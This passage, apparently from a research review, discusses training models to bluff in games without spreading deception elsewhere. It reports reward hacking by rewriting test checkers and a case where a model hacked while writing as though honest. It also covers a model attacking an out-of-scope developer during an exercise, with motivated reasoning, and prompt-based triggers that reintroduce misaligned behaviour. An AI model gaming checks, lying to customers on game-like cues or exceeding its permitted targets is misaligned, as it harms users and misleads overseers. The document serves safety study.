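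Reversing the order is dangerous. When Azarbal and colleagues encouraged misbehaviour during generation and removed the encouragement before the update, misbehaviour rose sharply, and the model could become a reward hacker even with perfect scoring. A developer might do this by accident if a program saves winning Werewolf transcripts without their prompts and another team later uses them for fine-tuning. The model would then learn, without the label, from bluffs that the label encouraged, so every saved transcript needs to keep its label.

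### What happened with reward hacking

Nearly all the reinforcement-learning evidence on inoculation comes from models that cheat on coding tasks. Some studies measure whether a model that has learned to cheat becomes misaligned in other ways. Others remove the instruction to cheat and measure whether the model still cheats on similar tasks. The equivalent of this second test for games would be to check whether a model still bluffs in unlabelled Werewolf. A developer who mainly cares about lies to customers may not mind if it does.

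The most encouraging result on broader misalignment comes from the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its production models. In a study there by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude. The prompt was present during both generation and training, and absent from the tests. When the researchers instead added a permissive prompt to finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. This is some evidence for Mallen's view that the prompt should be present when the behaviour happens. Jose and Stastny's reinforcement-learning runs, described earlier, also showed less misalignment with inoculation prompts.

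Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with open models. The models learned to hack reliably, but the wider misalignment was weak and inconsistent. It never averaged more than about 15% across their tests, and in the worst runs most of it came from one test about framing a colleague. The comparison of six instructions was inconclusive. On that test and another about disrupting a monitoring system, misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But each instruction had only one run, and all six runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model. Later experiments suggested that this penalty may have kept misalignment low.

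In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks and found even less misalignment to prevent. The models learned to cheat and carried some of the cheating over to new tasks, but showed almost no broader misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause it by telling the model, in very strong terms, never to hack. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the model's behaviour on the misalignment tests barely changed. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the prohibition. So rewarding a model for breaking an explicit rule doesn't always cause broader misalignment, at least over the roughly 50 training steps they tried.

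The results on continued cheating vary even more. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checked the answer, so a model could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the checker. One 7-billion-parameter model first learned from examples, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated more than 96% of the time. When the training prompt told the model to exploit the loophole, it cheated with that instruction and almost never without it.

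*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) found much less protection. Its model, Qwen3-4B, could pass a coding task by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Without any safeguard, it ended up doing this 79% of the time. With inoculation prompts, it hacked little in some runs and learned the hack almost completely in others. A later version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added medical conversations that partly rewarded sycophancy, and again highlighted variation between runs.

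Zhao and colleagues used the same loophole and the same model, and tested it under four system prompts.

| Prompt during the test | Hacking after ordinary training | Hacking after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% |
| No added prompt | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| Instruction not to hack | 53.6% | 39.1% |

The reduction was largest with no added prompt, but results there also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. A developer who tested only that condition would overestimate how well the model behaves as a "helpful assistant".

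### Why the results disagree

The studies started with very different amounts of misalignment. A prompt can't remove much misalignment from a model that shows little, and a difference of a few points between single runs may be chance. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may not associate hacking with immorality as strongly as Claude does, so learning to hack has less effect on their character. Bluffing at cards has an even weaker association with bad character. Dubiński and colleagues think inoculation works best when this association is weak. If both ideas are right, game labels should work well but may have little misalignment to prevent.

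The models also found their hacks in different ways. Khalifa and colleagues' model had already seen about 190 examples of cheating, and its prompt told it to use the loophole. Wong and colleagues' model normally took 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole, and one of their prompts said only that its "sole objective" was to pass the tests. A model that stumbles on a hack has less reason to connect it with a prompt that doesn't mention it. Wong and colleagues got the best protection when they added a description of the loophole to this prompt, which fits Mallen's argument. A model playing Werewolf in a labelled episode already knows what bluffing is, so it is probably closer to Khalifa and colleagues' model, but in an invented game it may be closer to Wong and colleagues' model.

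Reasoning may be another factor. Anthropic's models reasoned before answering in all its runs, whereas Wong and colleagues turned reasoning off to save money. But reasoning doesn't help if it hides what the model is doing. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model seemed to produce models that hacked while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. They saw this in only a few runs, but it is a reason to compare a werewolf's reasoning with its moves before assuming the label explains those moves.

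Several of the studies also found that models learned less with inoculation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 37.8% to 40.0% after inoculation and 43.3% to 45.4% after ordinary training. In Wong and colleagues' study, the prompt that protected best also reduced performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, the share of puzzles the model actually solved fell early in training and only partly recovered. Khalifa and colleagues got better results by penalising cheating, or by removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began.

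These drawbacks may be smaller in games. A model told to cheat on a coding task gets little practice at coding, but a model that bluffs well in Werewolf is still learning to play the game. The alternatives are also less useful in games, since a developer can't penalise every bluff and still teach the model to play.

### Adding honest examples

None of these experiments included honest, unlabelled examples for contrast. The earlier log-odds calculation suggested that adding them would lower the general tendency to bluff. The best evidence on how to use them comes from supervised training.

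Dymkiewicz and colleagues studied datasets in which most answers combined a useful habit with an unwanted one, such as giving historical context along with dangerous advice about extreme sports. Only 5% of the examples were clean, showing the useful habit alone. In *stratified inoculation prompting*, the clean examples appear under varied prompts that don't request the unwanted habit, and all the others get the inoculation prompt. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they filled 25% of the training positions, so each appeared about five times as often.

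The researchers tested the stratified method in six set-ups, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, the unwanted habit appeared less often under other prompts than after ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the useful habit. Repetition explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the same clean examples equally often but left the inoculation prompt on them, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified method.

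Varying the prompts on the clean examples, by using ordinary assistant prompts, irrelevant text and instructions not to show the unwanted habit, helped on average. In a set-up where the unwanted habit was writing poetically, giving every clean example the same "helpful assistant" prompt worked worse than ordinary inoculation, and varied prompts worked better than that single prompt. The 5% subset, once repeated, worked about as well as 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition. Repeating it further brought no consistent improvement.

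The clean examples also had to demonstrate something useful. When the useful habit was answering in French, clean answers in other languages kept the unwanted habit low but taught the model almost no French. For games, this suggests that contrast examples should involve the skills the developer wants the model to learn, such as working out what another person knows, and not just easy factual questions.

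Mistakenly putting examples with the unwanted habit under ordinary prompts made that habit considerably more common elsewhere, whereas the reverse mistake, as described earlier, did little harm. A developer who isn't sure whether a game transcript contains deception should therefore label it. The sorting errors in these experiments were random, though, and a real classifier is more likely to keep missing the same subtle cases. In Werewolf, those could be the insinuations that He and colleagues' models learned to use instead of outright lies.

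In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only the question and the scoring, and the model writes the answer, so a contrast example such as an unlabelled customer question becomes a bad one whenever the grader rewards a lie. Contrast examples can also stop having any effect. If all 16 answers to a question are honest and score the same, each score equals the group average and the weights don't change. If the model lies in 0.5% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of 16 will contain a lie to discourage. Supervised examples of honest answers keep training honesty even when the model isn't lying, so a developer might include some too.

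### A mixture of 10,000 episodes

The mixture below is an untested illustration. Its 75 to 25 split comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, whose evidence is from supervised fine-tuning. A group of attempts at the same prompt counts as one episode.

| Episodes | Game label | Task | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Yes | Werewolf, Diplomacy and poker with table talk | Winning |
| 1,500 | Yes | The same games, interrupted by a question from the user or operator | Winning, but only if the answer to the question is honest |
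| 1,000 | No | Customer questions where a lie would help meet a sales target | A truthful and useful answer |
| 750 | No | Explaining game rules and summarising finished games | Accuracy |
| 750 | No | Planning and advice that depend on what other people know or want | Sound advice that misleads nobody |

The 2,500 unlabelled episodes could come from 500 tasks, each used five times. The question about the laptop battery might appear once with no system prompt, once with "You are a helpful assistant", once with a shop's instructions, once after an irrelevant sentence and once after "This is not a game." The last version gives the model practice at being honest when a customer mentions games.

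A developer with plenty of assistant tasks could use 2,500 different ones instead of repeating tasks under five prompts. Repetition is mainly useful when few tasks have answers that a grader can check for honesty. It also means that a faulty answer key would reward the same lie under all five prompts.

Most of the checking should go into the unlabelled episodes. If the grader accepts lies in 4% of the 1,000 sales questions, 40 episodes train the model to lie to customers, with no label marking the lies as part of a game. If players win honestly in 4% of the 7,500 labelled games, those 300 episodes probably do no harm.

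The split by episodes can also be misleading. Suppose the model writes 2,000 words in a typical game and 200 in an assistant task. The games then produce 15 million words and the assistant tasks 500,000. If the algorithm gives every word equal weight, as some versions do, the honest assistant tasks would make up about 3% of the training instead of 25%. The developer would then need to weight episodes equally or add many more assistant tasks.

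## When labelled behaviour appears outside games

A model trained on such a mixture could pass every honesty test its developer runs and still lie to a customer whose message resembles a game prompt, because the label that permits bluffing in a game can later trigger it outside games. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

### When part of a label is enough

The earlier log-odds example treated the label as either present or absent, with b as the model's general tendency to bluff and w as the amount the label adds to it. A real label has several parts, such as the word "game", a list of players, a secret role and permission to lie. Each part may carry some of w, and an ordinary prompt can contain some parts without the others.

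Suppose training with contrast examples has left b at −5 and w at 7.94, as before. The full label gives log-odds of 2.94, and the model bluffs 95% of the time. If a customer's message contains features that carry a quarter of w, the log-odds are

−5 + 0.25 × 7.94 = −3.02

which is about 5%. If they carry half of w, the result is

−5 + 0.5 × 7.94 = −1.03

or about 26%. A developer who tests only plain customer questions would measure 0.7% and miss both.

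Contrast examples still help in this invented case. Without them, b was −3.03 and w was 5.97, and half the label would produce bluffing 49% of the time. Contrast examples should help more when they contain the shared features. If the model earns reward for honest haggling in an unlabelled task, training moves weight from "I have a private budget" to the permission to lie.

### Triggers with and without a label

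Removing the label wouldn't remove the risk, because the subject of the training examples can also become a cue for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When the researchers reworded those questions to involve the sea, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. Unlabelled Werewolf games mixed with honest assistant work have a similar structure, so talk of secret roles and votes could become a cue for deception.

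The format of an answer can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it with and without a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. Without the prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With the prompt, the rate was 25.0% at that proportion and 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. Cutting the number of bluffing episodes may therefore do little to weaken the trigger.

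Honest training after the games might do more. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%. But the kind of honest training matters. In Anthropic's work on reward hacking, as Dubiński and colleagues describe it, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, while up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

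Inoculation prompts can create new triggers for misaligned behaviour. After training on insecure code under "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Those prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The truth-seeking prompt shares little with the training prompt except the opening "You are a…", which many developers also use to begin the instructions for a customer-service assistant.

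Another experiment used role-play. The researchers mixed 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the nine models where inoculation had worked made the claim close to 100% of the time. Models trained without this prompt did not claim to be Hitler when given it, so inoculation had created the trigger.

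Even a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", made the inoculated models claim to be Hitler at a substantial rate. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced the claim 90% of the time in others. That prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so the 90% result is weaker evidence than it looks. Broader misalignment changed less. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the training prompt was used again.

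A denial may work as a trigger because it shares most of its words with the statement it denies, and training never required the model to distinguish the two. The teaching-purposes control from the first section shows the same effect. Its training prompts asked for code with deliberate flaws, while the test prompt mentioned a class and said that the answer did not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with that test prompt and almost never without it. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time with the prompt.

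The behaviour spreads less widely with some prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues instead asked for an answer that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, only close paraphrases made the model claim to be Hitler, though some other prompts still increased broader misalignment. They warn against treating either wording as typical, so a developer can't assume that a game label will limit the spread as well as this wording did.

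### Why reinforcement learning may leave a weaker trigger

Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, weakens the trigger in some models but not others. When Dubiński and colleagues restored the "as if playing a game" trivia prompt after such training, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers only 2.1% of the time, but Qwen3-32B still gave them 15.1% of the time. Written reasoning had helped DeepSeek but didn't help Qwen, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time with it.

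A finer comparison suggests that the important factor is how improbable the training answers are under the model being trained. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five sets by the probability that model assigned to them. After training on the least improbable set, DeepSeek's rate under the original prompt was 0.2%. It rose to 8.7% for the fourth set and then fell slightly for the fifth. Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the same range.

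For games, this makes the imitation stage look riskier than the reinforcement learning that follows. He et al. first trained their Werewolf model to copy winning turns from larger models, and those turns probably contained bluffs the small model would rarely have produced. A developer could replace those turns with labelled ones the small model wrote itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not. They rewarded models for giving dangerous advice while following formatting instructions, such as ending every sentence with a particular word. Some models had first learned about the invented quarantine word described earlier, and others trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt. After training, the researchers removed the word and the prompt and added new formatting instructions to the test questions. Misalignment rose noticeably in the models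 that had learned the word and hardly at all in those trained with the ordinary prompt.

The researchers suggest that a model readily links bad behaviour to something in its context. It links the behaviour to an explicit prompt if there is one, and can link it to the format if there isn't. If so, a plainly worded game label might stop seat numbers and turn markers from becoming cues. The protection wasn't reliable, though. In a simpler version of the task, which rewarded only dangerous advice, the misalignment spread beyond the prompt in at least one run with ordinary inoculation prompting.

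### Assistant work that looks like a game

The failures below are predictions that extend findings on advice, code and trivia to bluffing. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on a bluffing game.

| Request | What it shares with the training games | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a salary negotiation | A private figure, an opponent and a series of offers | The model drafts an email that mentions a rival job offer the user doesn't have |
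| A sales call | A target to meet and a person to persuade | The model tells the buyer that another customer is about to take the last one |
| A role-play | An assigned identity and an instruction to stay in character | The user steps out of the scene to ask a real question, and the model answers with something it made up for the character |
| "Let's play" | The words that open a game, without its rules | The model gives false answers in a quiz that the user is taking to revise for an exam |

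The negotiation and the sales call seem the most worrying. They share several features with the price negotiation used in training, and lying may help the model follow its instructions. The user may also never discover the lie. If the employer believes the invented job offer, the user gets the raise and has no reason to complain.

The Hitler experiment gives some direct support for the role-play case, although its training prompt mentioned role-play explicitly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that training data framed as fiction could still make a model misaligned. Suppose a user practises Spanish with the model playing a hotel receptionist, then asks in English whether their actual booking is refundable. The model has no access to the booking, and in training it often won by sounding certain about things it didn't know.

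The prediction about "let's play" has weaker support. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek on another model's trivia answers, with the written reasoning either included or removed, only the exact game-like prompt noticeably raised misalignment. A variant without the instruction to lie left misalignment near the original model's rate. However, the role-play experiment makes it more plausible that even a user who writes "this isn't a game" could trigger the behaviour.

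The lies would probably be milder than the triggered behaviour in these experiments. When the cue was present, Dubiński and colleagues' models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to their training. Bluffing at cards is far less malicious, so the cue may trigger only bluffing, though that would still harm someone relying on the model in a negotiation.

### Making the trigger harder to reach

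A developer could add something to the label that no customer would write by accident. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this with the password clause described earlier, and they suggest deleting the password from users' messages before they reach the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the same method on harmful advice about extreme sports. The method weakened the response to the English training prompt, but variants of the password could bring the bad behaviour back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues, however, found altered passwords much less effective than the correct one, so it is unclear how exact the match has to be.

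The label could also be an invented word, but the behaviour tied to the quarantine word appeared without it. After the training on risky advice, O'Brien and colleagues told the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", "in simulation mode" or "in sandbox mode".

| System prompt | Misaligned answers to requests for advice | Misaligned answers in broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
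| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts produced rates between 0% and 2%. The result for "simulation" counts against labelling a game a simulation, since people run simulations at work every day.

Africa and Holmes avoided more of this leakage by using a token (an entry in the model's vocabulary) that no typed text can produce. They first trained the numbers that represent the token and left the rest of the model unchanged. For this they used questions about roughly a thousand pairs of answers, one with the bad behaviour and one without, such as which answer showed more of it. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of the bad behaviour with the token as the entire system prompt, mixed in some good examples, and deleted the token before deployment.

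Africa and Holmes compared the token with stratified inoculation, which keeps an English training prompt and adds honest examples for contrast. In the main tasks that could show a difference, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and at most 8% with the token. For Qwen on extreme sports, the rate was 32.1% after stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the token. They also tried 21 typed prompts, including the English one, translations of it and malicious personas. On sports and finance, none made the trained model's advice noticeably more dangerous than the original model's.

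The token had to be trained and kept separate from English. When the researchers copied the numbers for the word "thing" into the token without training it, typing "thing" brought the behaviour back in two of the three models. Starting the token from "dangerous" instead raised one model's response to the English prompt to 23%. When the researchers added the token to an English training prompt, the behaviour stayed tied to the English. A similar link to English may explain why the quarantine word leaked, since O'Brien and colleagues had explained it in thousands of English documents and placed it inside English sentences.

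The token failed on two tasks that resemble bluffing more than reckless sports advice does. In one, the model learned sycophancy by agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Without the training prompt, Qwen still agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time after training with the token, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation. Because the behaviour appears without a trigger, making the trigger unreachable can't prevent it.

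The other task was harassment. Given the English prompt, which asked for a very mean reply, Qwen with the token scored 50 out of 100 for harassment, compared with 25 after stratified inoculation. The untrained model scored 59 because it already followed that instruction. Most models also already understand requests to bluff and often follow them, so hiding the training label wouldn't stop a model from bluffing when a user asks it to.

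*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the text with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. The researchers trained one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour and froze it, then trained a second adapter on the real task with the first attached. They deployed only the second. In games, the first adapter would already produce the lying, so the second should learn more of the remaining skills, such as working out who is on which side.

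In three set-ups where inoculation prompting had created triggers, the researchers tried prompts that negated the training prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new triggers with the plain adapter. The two more elaborate versions preserved more of the useful behaviour, but one added weak triggers in one set-up and the other added clear ones in two. But in Africa and Holmes's comparison on extreme sports, the plain adapter erased the useful habit that the developer wanted to keep. A developer who trains on poker to improve reasoning could lose the improvement along with the bluffing.

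Consistency training leaves the trigger in place and trains the model to ignore it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with three models trained on harmful advice under an inoculation prompt. The models trained on extreme sports gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt, but gave them 28.9 to 40.4% of the time with the training prompt restored. The researchers collected each model's answers without the prompt and trained it to give the same answers with the prompt. Training on fewer than 200 examples per model brought the rate close to zero, while training on 200 ordinary instructions only partly reduced it.

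The improvement extended to other wordings. Of the 17 further system prompts tested, those that were paraphrases or indirect personas produced at most 3% misaligned answers on extreme sports. On medical and financial advice, however, one openly malicious prompt still had a clear effect. The method also relies on the model's ordinary answers being good. If a model already lies to customers without the label, consistency training would teach it to lie with the label as well. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training reinforced existing misalignment.

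### A model that still has to play

Most of these methods come from work on behaviour that few developers would want users to see, such as telling a beginner to skip the safety gear. But a user who asks for a game of Werewolf wants an opponent who can lie, and will ask in ordinary words that don't include a hidden trigger. If the model could bluff only when given the trigger, it would play honestly and lose. If it bluffed anyway, the trigger would be doing little to contain the bluffing.

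Hidden triggers fit better when the developer trains on games only to improve reasoning or negotiation skills and doesn't need the finished model to bluff. A deleted token or adapter then seems worth trying, as long as the skills survive. Africa and Holmes had mixed results preserving a useful habit, which in their main tasks was adding historical background to an answer. Two of their models kept it about as well as after stratified inoculation, or better, except in one financial-advice comparison with a related control. The third, OLMo, kept it in only 15 to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. Gradient routing, which deletes the weights that learned the bad behaviour, preserved the habit better in OLMo but worse in the other two.

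Africa and Holmes found that putting the token back restored the hidden behaviour, so a company that runs a Werewolf app could instead insert the token when a game starts and remove it when the game ends. A customer using the same model for shopping advice would not encounter the behaviour.

During the game, however, the trigger would always be active. If a player paused to ask whether a subscription renews automatically, the prompt would still push the model towards lying as strongly as it does during play. The developer would still need the training episodes in which a user interrupts the game and the model earns reward only for an honest answer.

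Consistency training could help with these interruptions if the developer applies it only to ordinary questions. The developer could put the label in front of questions such as the one about the laptop battery and train the model to answer as it does without the label. The developer would leave game moves out of this training, because applying it to every labelled prompt would remove the bluffs along with the lies. This combination is a suggestion, and the developer would need to test whether the model still plays as well afterwards.

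For a general assistant, a visible label paired with similar-looking tasks that require honesty seems more practical than a hidden trigger, because there is no app to mark when a game has begun. When a user writes "let's play" and then asks about their medicines, the model has to infer which messages belong to the game.

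## Whether models can tell a game from a real situation

A model needs three separate abilities to work out which messages belong to a game. Its internal activity has to differ between a move in Werewolf and a question about medicines. It has to be able to state the difference when someone asks. It also has to act on the difference while pursuing another goal, such as winning a vote or closing a sale. Only this third ability protects a real customer, because a model selling a used laptop could correctly answer that the customer is real and, a moment later, invent a service history for the laptop.

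Researchers have mostly studied these abilities through evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that a conversation is a test rather than real use. This is the nearest evidence available, but tests differ from games, and a conversation can be either, both or neither.

| | Real use | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Game | A family plays Werewolf with the model on a train | A researcher measures the model's win rate at Werewolf |
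| Not a game | A customer asks whether a laptop battery is original | A researcher asks the same question to check the model's honesty |

A game label should permit bluffing only in the top row. A model that bluffed whenever it recognised a test would be too honest with the family and would lie to the researcher who asks about the battery.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the output would go to a real user or to an evaluator. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

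The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's family did best, so current models can probably do better. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

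Some of the cues the models used were poor. All the judges tended to rate conversations as more realistic when a Claude model had written the replies, and which model wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variance in the scores. Models also disagreed when cues conflicted. On a benchmark of realistic office tasks, GPT-5.4 more often based its judgment on the underlying work, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of evaluation. Two models could disagree in the same way about a real salary negotiation that opens with "let's play this out".

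Models find it much harder to recognise a test that closely imitates real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took tasks from their institute's own coding sessions and re-ran them in a simulation. When shown a real session beside a simulated one, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than guessing. Models could still recognise simulated sessions that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task was suspicious even when the surroundings looked right.

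Werewolf has strong cues of this kind, whereas an unlabelled practice sale may have none.

### Knowing without saying

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at whether the internal activity of six open models differs between real use and evaluation. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one telling it that it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two as a direction, and scored new prompts by how far along it the model's activity fell. They then compared real user chats with prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

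At the best layer of each network, the AUROC was above 0.7, meaning the score put a real chat and a MASK prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time. That is well above chance but far from reliable, and some layers did worse than chance. Real chats and MASK prompts also differ in subject and style, which may account for part of the signal.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. A strong internal signal didn't reliably coincide with voiced suspicion either, as the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19. Yet when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, the models mentioned tests more often, so the internal signal can affect what a model writes. A developer who searches transcripts for phrases like "this is only a game" could therefore miss many conversations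 that the model represents as games.

A model told that it is deployed may still classify the interaction as an evaluation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt that they were deployed, then asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. The models answered yes 15 to 55% of the time. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. In a related test, versions of three models that reasoned before answering suspected an evaluation more often than versions that didn't, by 9 to 31 points.

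The result shows that the style of a message can outweigh an explicit statement in the system prompt. A shop that adds "these are real customers" to its prompt can't assume the model will accept it, particularly when a customer's message reads like a quiz question. The result doesn't show that models are bad at recognising real use, because the experiment was a test, the system prompt was false, and the models were right to be suspicious.

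### Lies told in character

In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply begins "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assures the President that every document is safe. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the model may be writing fiction for a reader who knows it is fiction.

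Researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like the MASK scenarios in real use. All but one found most kinds of MASK scenario much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the prompt author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. The question about plausibility may itself have raised the doubt, so these answers don't prove that the models recognized the scenarios as artificial while responding to them.

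If a model trained on Werewolf lies more in an elaborate story, it may have become more willing to play a role without becoming less honest with customers, so the result is ambiguous evidence of spillover. In deployment, the greater concern is that a model might treat a real conversation as fiction. A shop's system prompt often gives the assistant a name, a personality and a sales target, much as a story would. The model might then play the salesman as a character while the customer believes what it says.

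Models can leave some roles easily. After the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when told "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" But when the system prompt stated "You are Qwen", a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop that identity. Neither "Pretend you are Qwen" nor implausible characters had this effect. Smith and colleagues suspect that the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself. This favours a label that gives the model a part to play over one that assigns it an identity.

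Smith and colleagues use a poker bluff as an example of tactical deception, because the player bets to change what an opponent believes and would bet differently against a different opponent. They contrast it with a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which may only be reacting to the name. A model that bluffs because the game label has become a learned trigger may be more like the Alice model, and getting better at recognising games might not change its behaviour.

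### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing models on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, where the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text from specified machines. During the exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to compromise a software project belonging to a real developer who had no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as "personas" in the exercise.

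Capture the flag is a game, and the prompt introduced it as a competition. Players may attack certain machines, just as a model may lie to certain players in an episode labeled as a game. Mythos 5 treated the permission to attack as covering somebody who had never agreed to play. Although the incident involved hacking rather than conversation, it is closer than most work on evaluation awareness to a case where a game label's permission to lie spreads outside the game.

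Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the moment before a harmful step. In long tasks, a program periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took one of these summaries, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was real and unconnected with the exercise. These included the age of the developer's account, which was older than the exercise, and a warning about consequences for real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nobody was at risk. The researchers also asked the model direct questions about the developer in a separate test.

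After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such instructions would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might give them more weight.

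Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued in situations where, when asked, they said continuing would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though its reasoning also showed more suspicion that the exercise was an alignment test.

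Mythos 5 kept claiming that the developer was simulated, and when the researchers asked why, it often gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17% it argued that a real exercise would never target an outsider, so this outsider had to be part of the exercise. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, although it was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured simulation. The claims also became more common as the attack went on, even though in 18 of 25 runs a separate model judged that the new evidence pointed against simulation.

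The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training details, so their evidence for this cause is indirect. If they are right, how well a model recognises games in a neutral quiz could be a poor guide to how it behaves at work. For example, a shop assistant with a sales target benefits from deciding that the customer is a player in a game, because lying to make the sale then seems allowed.

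To test whether the incident was isolated, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step against an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct claim that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its result is hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test. Their lower attack rate may mean that they are safer, or only that they are better at recognizing tests.

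### When the prompt is wrong about reality

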